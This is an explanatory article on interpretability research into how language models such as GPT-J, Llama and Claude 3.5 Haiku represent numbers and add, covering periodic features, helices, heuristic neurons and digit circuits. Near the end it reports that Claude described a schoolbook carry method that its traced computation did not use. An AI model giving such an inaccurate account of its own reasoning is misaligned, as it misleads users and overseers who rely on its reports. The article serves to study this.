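The transformer reached a κ of 96% at T = 2 and 85% at T = 10. Gated DeltaNet, a recent type of recurrent network, reached 95% and 78%. The LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, stayed near chance, although it had more power at period 10 than the transformer. Its spectrum closely resembled that of the raw number counts, so it may have learned little about numbers beyond how common they are. Making the LSTM shallower didn't help, but adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input as in a transformer, raised κ to 85% at T = 2 and 39% at T = 10.

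They also altered the training text or how much of it the transformer could see at once. None of these changes noticeably affected the spikes, but they had large effects on the probes:

| Change to training | κ at T = 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| At most eight number tokens can interact | 77.2% |
| The model sees only 64 tokens at a time | 72.0% |
| No two number tokens can interact | 45.0% |
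| The model sees only two tokens at a time | 40.6% |
| Runs of numbers come from other documents | 28.8% |
| Each number is a random draw that keeps only the overall frequencies | About 0% |

The last row separates the two effects most clearly. Token frequencies alone produce the spikes, but the embeddings then contain no linearly readable remainders. To learn those remainders, the transformer needs information about which words and which other numbers occur near each number. κ falls when numbers come from the wrong documents and when numbers can't interact with one another, so both sources help.

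The difference also affects later learning. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of these transformers on six-digit and nine-digit addition. The one trained on normal text learned much faster than the one trained on randomly drawn numbers, although both had spikes at the start. The two models also differed in other ways, so readable remainders may not be the only reason one learned faster.

### Remainders from written addition

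Text is not the only possible source of usable remainders. The same researchers trained transformers from scratch on nine-digit addition, with numbers split into tokens of up to three digits. Each token of the answer is then

c_i = (a_i + b_i + γ_i) mod 1000

Here a_i and b_i are the matching three-digit pieces of the two numbers, and γ_i is a carry of 0 or 1. Writing the sum in pieces therefore turns each piece into a modular addition problem, even though the whole sum never wraps around. Probes for remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 became almost perfectly accurate. The same group had earlier failed to find remainders reliably in sums that fit in one token, which don't require modular addition.

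The periods also changed with the base in which numbers were written. When a model was trained on six-digit addition in base 15, probes could read remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, the probes stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the factors of the base, because 10 = 2 × 5 and 15 = 3 × 5 split into smaller, independent remainder problems, whereas 16 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 does not. Three bases are too few to establish such a rule, but they show that the periods 2, 5 and 10 are not inherent to addition by neural networks. The model gets them from the way people write numbers, so even its less familiar quantities have a partly human origin.

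Pretrained models can also represent remainders for other periods. All eight models that Fu and colleagues probed had nearly perfect scores for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. The smaller models were mostly at chance for 7 and 9, but DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 84% and 92%. It is not known whether it uses those remainders for anything.

### Reading a spectrum

A spiky spectrum alone is not evidence that a model computes with remainders, since a list of word counts has one too. This problem affects part of the 2024 account, in which Zhou and colleagues obtained each layer's spectrum by multiplying its output by W_U. GPT-2 uses the same table of number vectors for W_U as for its input embeddings. If that table has spikes at 2, 5 and 10, multiplying a random vector by it will tend to produce logits with those spikes. The presence of spikes in a layer's logits is therefore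 weak evidence of what the layer computes.

The main conclusion about GPT-2 XL is better supported. Fu and colleagues found that its embeddings have spikes and that remainders can also be read from them, with κ above 98% at T = 2, 5 and 10. The wave of period 2 almost always favoured the correct parity, whereas a random vector would give waves that peak in random places. Removing high or low frequencies produced the mistakes that the account predicts. The evidence that Phi-2 adds in the same way is much weaker, because the 2024 study reports only spectra and error patterns for it.

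*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that probes built from sine waves could decode numbers in ordinary sentences throughout the layers of six models. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that the embeddings of one model, OLMo 2 32B, didn't follow the periodic pattern. In models that did, numbers whose embeddings deviated from the pattern accounted for some of the arithmetic mistakes, and moving those embeddings closer to it improved accuracy. This is causal evidence that the pattern helps with arithmetic, but it doesn't identify the algorithm that uses it.

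Each filter used on GPT-2 XL removed a whole range of frequencies and left the rest of the activations in place. This was a much coarser test than that of Nanda and colleagues, who kept only five frequencies in their small network's MLP. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports a similar test on other small models of modular arithmetic, with the same result.

A linear probe can sometimes read the remainders of the inputs from a model's activations but not the remainder of their sum. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B to add numbers of up to 15 digits, and it reached 94% accuracy. At the position where the answer begins, a linear probe recovered the last digits of the two inputs (their remainders after division by 10) 87% and 98% of the time. It recovered the last digit of the sum only 12.7% of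 the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The model writes the leading digits first, so it may not need the sum's last digit until later. Extra training that encouraged the model to represent numerical structure raised the probe's accuracy for the sum's last digit to 84.8%, but the model still got only 0.1% of sums right when the numbers had 18 or 19 digits.

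## Numbers on a helix in GPT-J

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark of MIT studied pretrained models without fine-tuning them. Zhou and colleagues had analyzed a fine-tuned GPT-2 XL and had only preliminary results for models they hadn't fine-tuned. Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all 10,000 sums a + b with a and b from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly, respectively. All three have a single token for each of the numbers involved. Most of the analysis concerns GPT-J, because its MLP neurons have no gates and are easier to interpret than Llama's.

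### Nine values for one number

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the numbers up to 360 and took a Fourier transform of the residual stream after layer 0, the first layer. They found strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. They also used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Position along the leading direction rose almost linearly from 0 to 99 and then jumped at 100, so GPT-J seems to store three-digit numbers differently than smaller ones.

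Kantamneni and Tegmark call their analysis of the spectrum preliminary and use it only to choose which shape to test. The spectrum is weak evidence because the spike at period 2 vanished when they included one more number, and Fu and colleagues later found the same spikes in plain word counts.

The shape combines the line with the circles:

helix(a) = C B(a)^T

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

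With a single period, a point would trace an ordinary helix, circling while moving steadily forward. Here four circles are combined with one line, so the shape is a generalized helix. The matrix C has one column for each of the nine values, and each column is a direction in the residual stream.

The period of 100 is partly the researchers' choice. The spectrum had many slow waves, and they picked this one because it was strong and because people write numbers in base 10. Subhash Kantamneni explains in a blog post about the work that they added the line because it is hard to see how a model could compute which of two numbers is greater from periodic features alone.

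For 17, 25 and their sum, the nine values are as follows, with each circle's cosine and sine in brackets.

| Number | Line | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 17 | (−1, 0) | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.31, −0.95) | (0.48, 0.88) |
| 25 | 25 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 42 | 42 | (1, 0) | (−0.81, 0.59) | (0.31, 0.95) | (−0.88, 0.48) |

The sine for period 2 is zero for every whole number, so only eight of the nine values ever change. The entries for 17 and 25 on the line add up to the entry for 42. On the circles, the angles add up, but the sines and cosines don't. On the circle of period 100, 17 is at 61.2°, 25 is at 90° and 42 is at 151.2°. The cosines of 17 and 25 for period 2 add up to −2, but the cosine of 42 is 1. The numbers 42 and 142 have the same position on all four circles and differ only on the line.

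To find C for each layer, Kantamneni and Tegmark reduced that layer's activations at the token for a to 100 dimensions with PCA, then fitted the nine values by linear regression.

### Patching in the fitted helix

A good fit shows only that the activations have roughly this shape. To find out whether the model uses it, the researchers overwrote real activations with the fitted ones. Suppose GPT-J is working on 60 + 25. At one layer, they replace the activation at the token 60 with helix(17), a vector computed from the formula, and measure how far the logit of 42 rises:

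logit difference = logit of (a + b) after the patch − logit of (a + b) before the patch

They averaged this over 100 pairs of prompts and compared the helix with four alternatives. One was the real activation for 17, which shows the most that any fit could be expected to achieve. The others were the circles without the line, the first nine principal components of the real activation, and a polynomial fit with the nine terms a, a², …, a⁹. They repeated the test on five more tasks. Each figure below is for the best layer.

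| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x in x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

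For addition, the helix has 86% of the effect of the real activation. The polynomial does worse, even though it also has nine terms and identifies the number exactly. So the model evidently needs more than a vector that identifies the number. It seems to need detail such as the alternation between odd and even, which a degree-nine polynomial can't reproduce a hundred times.

The line matters much less than the circles. Removing it lowers the result by only 0.38, presumably because the circle of period 100 already gives each number from 0 to 99 its own position. So for the inputs, the evidence is stronger for circles than for a full helix.

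Nine free directions might fit almost anything, so Kantamneni and Tegmark ran several controls:

- They fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched only with the other 20%. It still beat PCA.
- They shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting. The resulting helix had no causal effect.
- They fitted a helix with period 100 to the numbers that don't end in 3, and then projected 3, 13, …, 93 onto it. These landed roughly where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95.
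- They deleted the helix directions from the residual stream. This damaged addition about as much as deleting the entire activation at that token.

The shuffling control is the most important because it rules out the possibility that the formula would work for any arrangement of the numbers. The test with numbers ending in 3 covers only the longest circle, so it does not show that the shorter ones are also continuous.

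The helix does worse than PCA on three of the other tasks: division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation. For these tasks, the leading directions of the real activation must contain something useful that the helix lacks. On division, even the polynomial does as well as the helix, perhaps because the answer depends mostly on the size of a. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the helix is enough for addition but doesn't fully describe how GPT-J represents numbers.

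Kantamneni and Tegmark also write that their result for addition suggests they have found the correct "variables" of the computation. But each patch replaced all nine values together, so it swapped one whole number for another. They tried fits with fewer circles, but they never changed the position on one circle while leaving the others in place, which they would need to do to show that the remainders are separate variables. On this evidence, the variable is an ordinary number, such as 17, and only its encoding is unfamiliar. They also point out that decimal digits can be described as a generalized helix with periods 10, 100 and so on.

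### Why a line would be too noisy

In principle, a model could add numbers using only their positions on a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that GPT-J also uses circles because they protect the answer from noise. As a preliminary test, they fitted a straight line to the first 50 principal components of GPT-J's activations for 0 to 99, and it matched closely (R² = 0.997). They then added numbers by adding their positions on this line, and counted a sum as correct if the result was closest to the position of the right answer. For answers below 100, this method got less than 20% right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80%.

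A rough calculation shows why a linear fit this close still gets most sums wrong. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of about 29, so an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of √0.003 × 29 ≈ 1.6. Adding two numbers with independent errors of this size gives a typical error of about 2.2, but the sum rounds to the right whole number only if its error is under 0.5. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that happens about 18% of the time.

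Circles with short periods help because they put neighbouring numbers far apart. The numbers 16, 17 and 18 are each 3.6° from the next on the circle of period 100, but on the circle of period 2, 17 is directly opposite 16 and 18. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the interpretability company Goodfire of work by Feucht and colleagues, offers the same explanation for Llama 3.1 8B, though it calls the matter an open question.

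The experiment does not show that a model needs circles. GPT-J has circles as well as a line, so training put little pressure on the line to become more exact. The GPT-2 XL that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch had no strong short-period waves, yet it added far more accurately than GPT-J's line would allow.

### From two helices to one

The model produces its answer at the last token, the equals sign, so information about both numbers has to get there. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J, which has 28 layers, adds in four steps:

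1. The tokens for a and b hold helix(a) and helix(b).
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into helix(a + b), with some help from attention.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, and a few more heads, turn helix(a + b) into logits.

They identify this with the Clock algorithm from small transformers.

To study the copying step, the researchers ranked all 448 attention heads by how much patching each one affects the answer. Twenty heads accounted for 83.9% of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of these mainly carry the helices for a and b to the last token. Five others, nearly all in layers 24 to 26, write the helix for the sum directly to the logits, and the remaining four do some of both. When the researchers replaced each head's output with only the helices that fit its proposed role, the 20 heads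 kept almost 80% of their combined effect.

The MLPs have more influence than attention. Patching only eleven of them, all between layers 14 and 27, produces 95% of the effect of patching every MLP. To separate the third step from the fourth, Kantamneni and Tegmark split each MLP's effect into a direct part, which goes straight to the logits, and an indirect part, which passes through later components. From layer 14 to layer 18, the effect is mostly indirect, and helix(a + b) fits the MLP outputs increasingly well. At layer 19, the fit gets worse and the direct part grows. We would expect this if the earlier MLPs produce the sum and the later ones convert it into an answer. At some layers, the nine values of helix(a + b) were also a better substitute for the last token's whole activation than 27 principal components.

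They then looked at single neurons. About 1% of GPT-J's MLP neurons, 4,587 of them, were enough for it to get 80% of the prompts right when all the others were fixed at their average values. For each of these neurons they modelled the preactivation, the weighted sum that a neuron takes before applying its non-linear function:

N(a, b) = Σ_t c_t t + Σ_t Σ_T c_(T,t) cos(2π(t − d_(T,t))/T)

Here t stands for a, b and a + b in turn, T takes the values 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the constants c and d are fitted separately for each neuron. Replacing the real preactivations with these formulas preserved roughly 75% of the performance. The terms in a and b were larger in the earlier layers, but from layer 19 the terms in a + b became the larger ones, which matches the division found in the MLP outputs.

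### The missing multiplication

The formula for the neurons describes only their preactivations, which are weighted sums of the residual stream. If the stream contains helices for a, b and a + b, then the preactivations will contain waves in a, b and a + b. This confirms what the neurons receive. But weighted sums can't combine positions on circles, so the model must combine them in the non-linear function that comes next. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that it uses the same trigonometric identities as the Clock, but say they could not isolate this computation.

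The evidence from GPT-J supports helices for a and b going in and a helix for a + b coming out, but it doesn't establish how the model computes one from the other. It is too early to call the method a Clock, because the Pizza networks also start from numbers on circles and end with scores that peak at the right sum.

Feucht and colleagues found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B whose gates may supply the multiplication, because a gated neuron multiplies two weighted sums. GPT-J's neurons have no gates, so that model must form the products in another way.

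The helix account is also weakest for Llama, even though Llama is by far the best of the three models at addition. The helix fits Llama's input numbers well and has a strong causal effect there, but replacing the activation at the last token with helix(a + b) works considerably worse than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think it likely that models combine several algorithms and that Llama's gated MLPs favour some that GPT-J lacks. Another group had already explained addition in the same three models by many simple heuristics in separate neurons.

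### Mistakes of ten

GPT-J gets 19.5% of the sums wrong, and its mistakes are a further test of the account. When its wrong answer is a number, it is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Forgotten carries may cause these errors, as they may the similar ones that Zhou and colleagues noticed.

Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether GPT-J was dropping carries. If it were, the answers that are 10 too low should come mostly from problems whose units digits add up to ten or more. They found no significant tendency of this kind. This test can't exclude a small effect, but dropped carries also couldn't explain the answers that are 10 too high.

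They attribute the model's errors to the last step instead. GPT-J's logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also score highly. The logits also gradually decrease as the numbers get larger, which would explain why the model's wrong answers are more often too low. Many of the neurons with the largest direct effects respond periodically, and they raise and lower the scores of answers with the same period. This is consistent with the researchers' explanation, but they did not correct any mistakes by changing the last step.

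### Later tests of the helix

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* presents its results as confirming and extending the helix work. In a small Llama model, a sine-wave probe trained on one layer could read numbers from most of the other layers, apart from the first and last. So the encoding stays much the same as a number passes through the model, though the evidence for this comes only from probing.

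Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, re-examined GPT-J, Pythia and Llama to test whether a helix best describes the shape of their number representations. They studied activations at the equals sign in addition and multiplication problems that the models solved correctly. For each of many quantities, such as the sum or one of its digits, they compared several shapes using a statistical score that favours a close fit and penalises unneeded flexibility. The shapes included a circle, a plain helix with one period, a torus (two circles combined) and a "ribbon", which is a helix whose radius changes with the number. In 1,457 comparisons, the ribbon scored best 1,208 times, the torus 230 times and the plain helix twice.

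This weakens the helix result less than it seems to. A ribbon is a helix with extra terms, and Kumar and colleagues regard their result as a refinement of it. They also did not test the ribbon against Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula, a generalized helix with four circles.

Their other finding casts more doubt on claims about which variable a shape represents. They removed the directions belonging to related quantities and checked whether the evidence for each shape grew stronger. In 81% of 1,330 cases it did not, and they classed the shape as inherited from the related quantities. Answer digits and carries never had a shape of their own. This is largely to be expected, since other quantities fully determine them, as the two units digits determine the carry. But it means that a neat curve for the carry would be poor evidence of a carry variable.

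Kumar and colleagues also deleted the directions that each shape occupies. For addition, this lowered accuracy by an average of 15.0 percentage points in GPT-J, 6.7 in Pythia and 2.0 in Llama. Deleting the larger subspace found by a probe lowered accuracy by 21.5, 15.5 and 6.3 points. The shapes account for most of the probe's effect in GPT-J but only about a third of it in Llama, so the geometric account again fits GPT-J best.

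The helix account fits a newer model, Google's Gemma 4 12B, less well. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) used distributed alignment search to find the directions that control Gemma's answer, and sorted them by how closely they align with Fourier features. Patching the 11 best-aligned directions recovered about 23% of the full causal effect, patching the other 11 recovered about 7%, and only patching both groups together recovered all of it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 11 best-aligned directions recovered about 84%. Setting the Fourier features directly to the values for a new number made that number the top answer in 52% of trials in Llama, but in only about 5% in Gemma, which is close to chance.

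Even the 84% for Llama should be interpreted cautiously, because those 11 directions are only the closest available to the Fourier subspace. On average, about 13% of their squared length lies within it, compared with 2.6% in Gemma. Gemma also reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, and Kantamneni and Tegmark had expected such models to need additional algorithms. Yet Gemma's later layers arrange the results of sums in a circle by their last digit, much as GPT-J does. Juan and colleagues conclude that the circle in Gemma is a sign of the computation, not the set of directions that drives it.

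## Rival descriptions of addition: digits, heuristics and periodic features

A sceptic could object that a circle of period 10 only encodes a number's last digit, and that a circle of period 2 only encodes whether the number is odd or even. On this view, GPT-J computes with variables that schoolchildren know, and they look strange only because they are expressed as sines and cosines.

The mathematics supports the sceptic up to a point. A marker that is 1 for numbers ending in 5 and 0 for all others contains the same waves as a preference for round numbers. It equals

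(1 + 2cos θ + 2cos 2θ + 2cos 3θ + 2cos 4θ + cos 5θ)/10, with θ = 2π(n − 5)/10

A model with ten separate markers, one for each last digit, would also have a spectrum with sharp peaks. But if the markers were equally strong, the wave of period 3⅓ (cos 3θ) would have as much power as the wave of period 10. Zhou and colleagues found no strong wave of period 3⅓ in GPT-2 XL, which is weak evidence that the model does not store last digits as ten unrelated symbols.

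### Rules in single neurons

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, explained arithmetic without periodic features. They worked mainly on Llama 3 8B, with prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in which both numbers were between 0 and 300. For addition, six attention heads and the MLPs were enough to preserve 97% of the model's score for the right answer. In the second half of the model, where the answer forms, the MLPs needed only 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the neurons in each.

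Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of inputs, and used the output matrix to find which answers the neuron makes more likely. One neuron in layer 24 is most active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of those answers. They call a rule like this a heuristic. Most of their rules concern one of the inputs or the result. A range rule applies when that number lies between two limits, and a remainder rule applies when dividing it by a certain number leaves a given remainder. A pattern rule applies when its digits fit a template, such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place.

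The remainder rules cover various divisors from 2 to 15, but not 10. Nikankin and colleagues excluded 10 because having a remainder of 5 after division by 10 is the same as fitting the pattern "ends in 5". Their scheme therefore classifies a neuron with period 10, by definition, as following a digit rule.

A neuron got a rule's label if at least 60% of the k prompts on which it was most active fitted the rule, where k is the number of prompts the rule covers. For neurons that promote answers directly, activation was weighted by how strongly the neuron promotes the right answer. For each of the four operations, 91% of the 3,200 selected neurons got at least one label. With such a low threshold and so many candidate rules, this figure doesn't show that the rules describe the neurons exactly.

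The ablations are better evidence. When the researchers switched off all the neurons labelled with a given rule, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts covered by that rule, and by less on other prompts. They also chose neurons separately for each prompt, using only the rules that should apply to it. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The labels evidently predict which neurons matter for which problems.

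Nikankin and colleagues argue that this is not a single algorithm. Each rule only slightly raises the score of the right answer, and many rules have gaps. For example, a neuron for even first numbers might fire for most of them but not for 226. On average, more neurons had rules that applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together those neurons raised the right answer's score slightly less. They think a true algorithm would be more robust. They accept that Fourier features play a part, but think these describe only part of the mechanism.

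Describing the rules as "unrelated" seems too strong for addition. A range rule and a last-digit rule complement each other, as slow and fast waves do in GPT-2 XL. Adding up the scores from both rules is a single procedure that the model can apply to every sum, even if the individual rules are unreliable. Whether this procedure counts as an algorithm depends on whether an algorithm must always be right.

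### Two descriptions of one neuron

An invented neuron shows why the same data can support both a digit rule and a wave. Suppose its input is a wave of period 10 that peaks when the sum s ends in 5, and the neuron outputs whatever exceeds a threshold of 0.85:

output = ReLU(cos(2π(s − 5)/10) − 0.85)

| Sum ends in | 5 | 4 or 6 | 3 or 7 | 2 or 8 | 1 or 9 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input wave | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 |
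| Output | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A neuron could receive a period-10 wave that peaks when the sum ends in 5, and have a threshold high enough that it fires only at the peak. "Period-10 wave" would then describe its input perfectly, and "fires when the sum ends in 5" would describe its output perfectly. With a threshold of 0, the neuron would also fire for sums ending in 3, 4, 6 and 7. Ranking prompts by activation, as Nikankin and colleagues did, would still label it "ends in 5", because sums ending in 5 would activate it most.

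Researchers could tell the descriptions apart by measuring the neuron's input when it is below the firing threshold. If the input comes from a separate marker for the digit 5, it should be about the same for the other nine digits. If it comes from a wave, it should be close to the threshold for 4 and 6 and lowest for 0. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark's wave formulas fit well, which favours the wave.

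An intervention would be more convincing. It would hold the rest of the residual stream fixed and slowly rotate the representation around the period-10 circle from the position of 4 to that of 6, passing through points that match no whole number. A wave neuron's input, measured before the threshold is applied, would follow a cosine, while a neuron that reads a separate marker wouldn't respond to the rotation.

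A neuron that promotes exactly one last digit has to write to several circles, because a single digit is a mixture of periods. In Llama 3.1 8B, Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons that each write mainly to the circle whose period matches the neuron's own firing pattern. These outputs are more consistent with periodic features than with digit detectors.

These tests would identify the encoding, but the variable could still be the last digit, stored on a circle. Researchers would have to change one periodic feature while leaving the others fixed to find out whether the model treats the last digit as one variable or as several periodic ones.

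### Digits on circles

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, give the strongest evidence for the sceptical view. For each digit position, they trained a probe that maps the residual stream to one of ten points on a circle. On held-out numbers up to 2,000, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, while Mistral splits numbers into digits, so the result does not depend on how the model tokenizes numbers.

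The same method with digits in base 9 or base 11 succeeded only 7% to 12% of the time. Base 5 did much better, at 67% and 72%, but worse than base 10. A probe that tried to place the whole number on one circle with 2,000 positions was right less than 1% of the time. The researchers concluded that the models represent digits instead of values.

The last comparison makes values harder to read than digits, because neighbours on a circle of 2,000 positions are only 0.18° apart, compared with 36° for digits. A probe can still read the value if it uses many periods together. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*, used probes that combine many sine waves and recovered whole numbers in ordinary text with over 90% accuracy in most of their tests.

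For the units digit, a digit circle and a wave of period 10 are identical. The tens digit is different because it stays at 1 from 10 to 19, while a wave of period 100 advances by 3.6° with every number. Yet a circular probe can't distinguish the two. If it rotates the period-100 wave back by 16.2°, all the numbers from 10 to 19 lie within 16.2° of the point for the digit 1, and the border with the next digit is 18° away. The probe would therefore read every tens digit correctly even if the model had only a smooth wave and no separate tens digit. A more informative test would be whether 19 and 20 are further apart than 18 and 19, as they would be in a digit code.

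The model's mistakes also don't show whether it uses digits or periodic features. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. When it added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its errors affected a single digit, often not the last. It was also about as good at comparing numbers that differ only in the units (94% correct) as numbers that differ only in the hundreds (92%). A noisy number line would not produce this pattern, but digits or periodic features could. Kantamneni and Tegmark used periodic features to explain why some of GPT-J's answers were off by 10.

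Levy and Geva also tested whether the model uses the digit circles. They gave Llama prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and rotated one digit's circle by half a turn at layer 3, which should add 5 to that digit and drop any carry. Rotating the circle for the tens digit of 375 should give 325. Depending on the digit, the model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, compared with under 1% when they edited a linear encoding. In 47% to 50% of cases it came close, for example with the digit off by one.

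They suggest that the model may have secondary representations, or that some information moves on before layer 3. The periodic account offers a more specific explanation for the near misses. Suppose the model reads the last digit from circles of period 2, 5 and 10 with equal weight, and a researcher flips only the period-10 circle of a number ending in 5. That circle now points to 0. The period-5 circle is also consistent with 0, because 0 and 5 share a position on it, but the period-2 circle still indicates an odd number. Adding the cosines gives 0 a score of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and 1 and 9 a score of 0.81 + 0.31 + 1 = 2.12 each, so the model would read 1 or 9, missing 0 by one.

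Turning the period-2 circle as well would test this. If the intended digit then appeared much more often, the model would be using parity separately, and "the last digit" would be a label for several variables. If the extra turn made no difference, one digit on one circle would be the simpler account.

### Swapping a digit without its carry

If a model computes with digits, we might expect to be able to change one digit of its answer without changing the others. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (*Modular Arithmetic*, 2025) tried this in several models. For each digit place, they selected MLP neurons whose activations distinguished between digit sums in that place, such as 7 + 1 and 4 + 5 in the units. They then swapped those neurons' activations between two problems. For example, if the activations of the units neurons for 261 + 512 = 773 replace those for 347 + 231 = 578, the answer should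 become 573.

In Llama 3 8B, the answer changed as predicted in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the figures were only 24%, 15% and 33.5%. Answers with the wrong digits replaced mostly gained much less probability, so the effect is fairly specific. However, the groups are very large, and in Llama 3 8B about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one of the groups.

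A further experiment tested whether the units neurons also control the carry into the tens. The source problem was one like 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 carries 1. Swapping its units neurons into 347 + 231 = 578 should give 582 if they control the carry as well as the last digit, and 572 if they control only the last digit. Across 200 such pairs, the answer without the carry gained much more probability than the answer with it. The result was similar when the researchers swapped the tens neurons and looked for a carry into the hundreds.

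This is good evidence against one version of the schoolbook method, in which the neurons that produce the units digit also make the tens neurons add 1. It doesn't show that the model doesn't compute a carry. The tens neurons could compute the carry directly from the inputs, which the swap leaves unchanged. Baeumel and colleagues think separate mechanisms probably handle carrying. They also selected their neurons using only problems without carries. A neuron that responds only to the carry would have stayed constant across those problems, so their search could not have found it.

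The carry experiment also poses a problem for the simplest periodic account. If the model combined an unchanged estimate of 578 with a new last digit of 2, it should favor 582, which is four away, over 572, which is six away. For other pairs, the nearest number would be the one without the carry, so the average over 200 pairs does not show which account is right. Sorting the pairs by these distances would be a simple test.

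Baeumel and colleagues propose that many of the heuristics found by Nikankin and colleagues are fragments of digit circuits. In a small exploratory study, they found a neuron for even results among the units neurons and one for results from 900 to 999 among the hundreds neurons. But the earlier neuron for results between 150 and 180 doesn't match any single digit. A slow wave or a rough estimate would describe it more naturally.

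How a model writes its answer also affects what it has to compute. Gemma 2 9B produces one digit at a time. Before the first digit of a three-digit answer, Baeumel and colleagues found a large group of neurons for the hundreds digit, a smaller, shorter-lived group for the tens, which may check for a carry, and none for the units. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on multiplication computes an explicit carry at spaces placed before each digit of the answer. It suggests that large pretrained models lack an explicit carry because their training data never required them to carry systematically.

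### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, without assuming in advance that it uses digits or periodic features. They trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using features that are rarely active, much as a sparse autoencoder does for activations. They then traced how these features lead to an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its exact last digit.

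On the exact path, some features respond to a number ending in 6 and others to a number ending in 9. Together they activate a feature for that combination, which promotes sums ending in 5. On the approximate path, features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for sums near 92. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

The combination features work like entries in a memorised addition table, and there is a mathematical reason for this intermediate step. Suppose a feature adds a contribution from each input and fires if the total is positive. If it fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because both pairs of problems contain the same inputs and so have the same combined total. Such a feature therefore can't detect "the sum is 5" directly, but it can detect one combination of digits, and a later feature can collect all the combinations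 with the same result.

When the researchers suppressed the feature for a first number ending in 6, the exact path weakened but the approximate path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. In another test, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal whose first volume would have appeared in 1960. Replacing the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9 changed the answer from 1995 to 1998. This is fairly direct evidence that the last digit is a causal variable in this model. Some results were less clear. Suppressing the 9 in 36 + 59 gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2.

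The paths are readable partly because people named the features, and the method captures only some of the computation. Periodic and digit-based descriptions can both fit the exact path, since its features repeat every ten numbers. The approximate path is harder to describe in terms of digits, because a feature for sums near 92 covers numbers with either an 8 or a 9 in the tens place.

When asked how it got 95, Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers also traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before. Anthropic suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. This is a single example, but it shows that a model's description of its method is poor evidence of the variables it uses.

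### Where the unfamiliarity lies

Most of the variables that researchers have found in language models' addition are ones a human might choose. Parity and the last digit have ordinary names, and causal experiments support a role for the last digit in both Llama 3 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even the periods that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B suggest decimal places, since 20, 50 and 100 are ten times 2, 5 and 10. The clearest exceptions are quantities that depend on more than one digit, such as "near 92" or a smooth position within each hundred.

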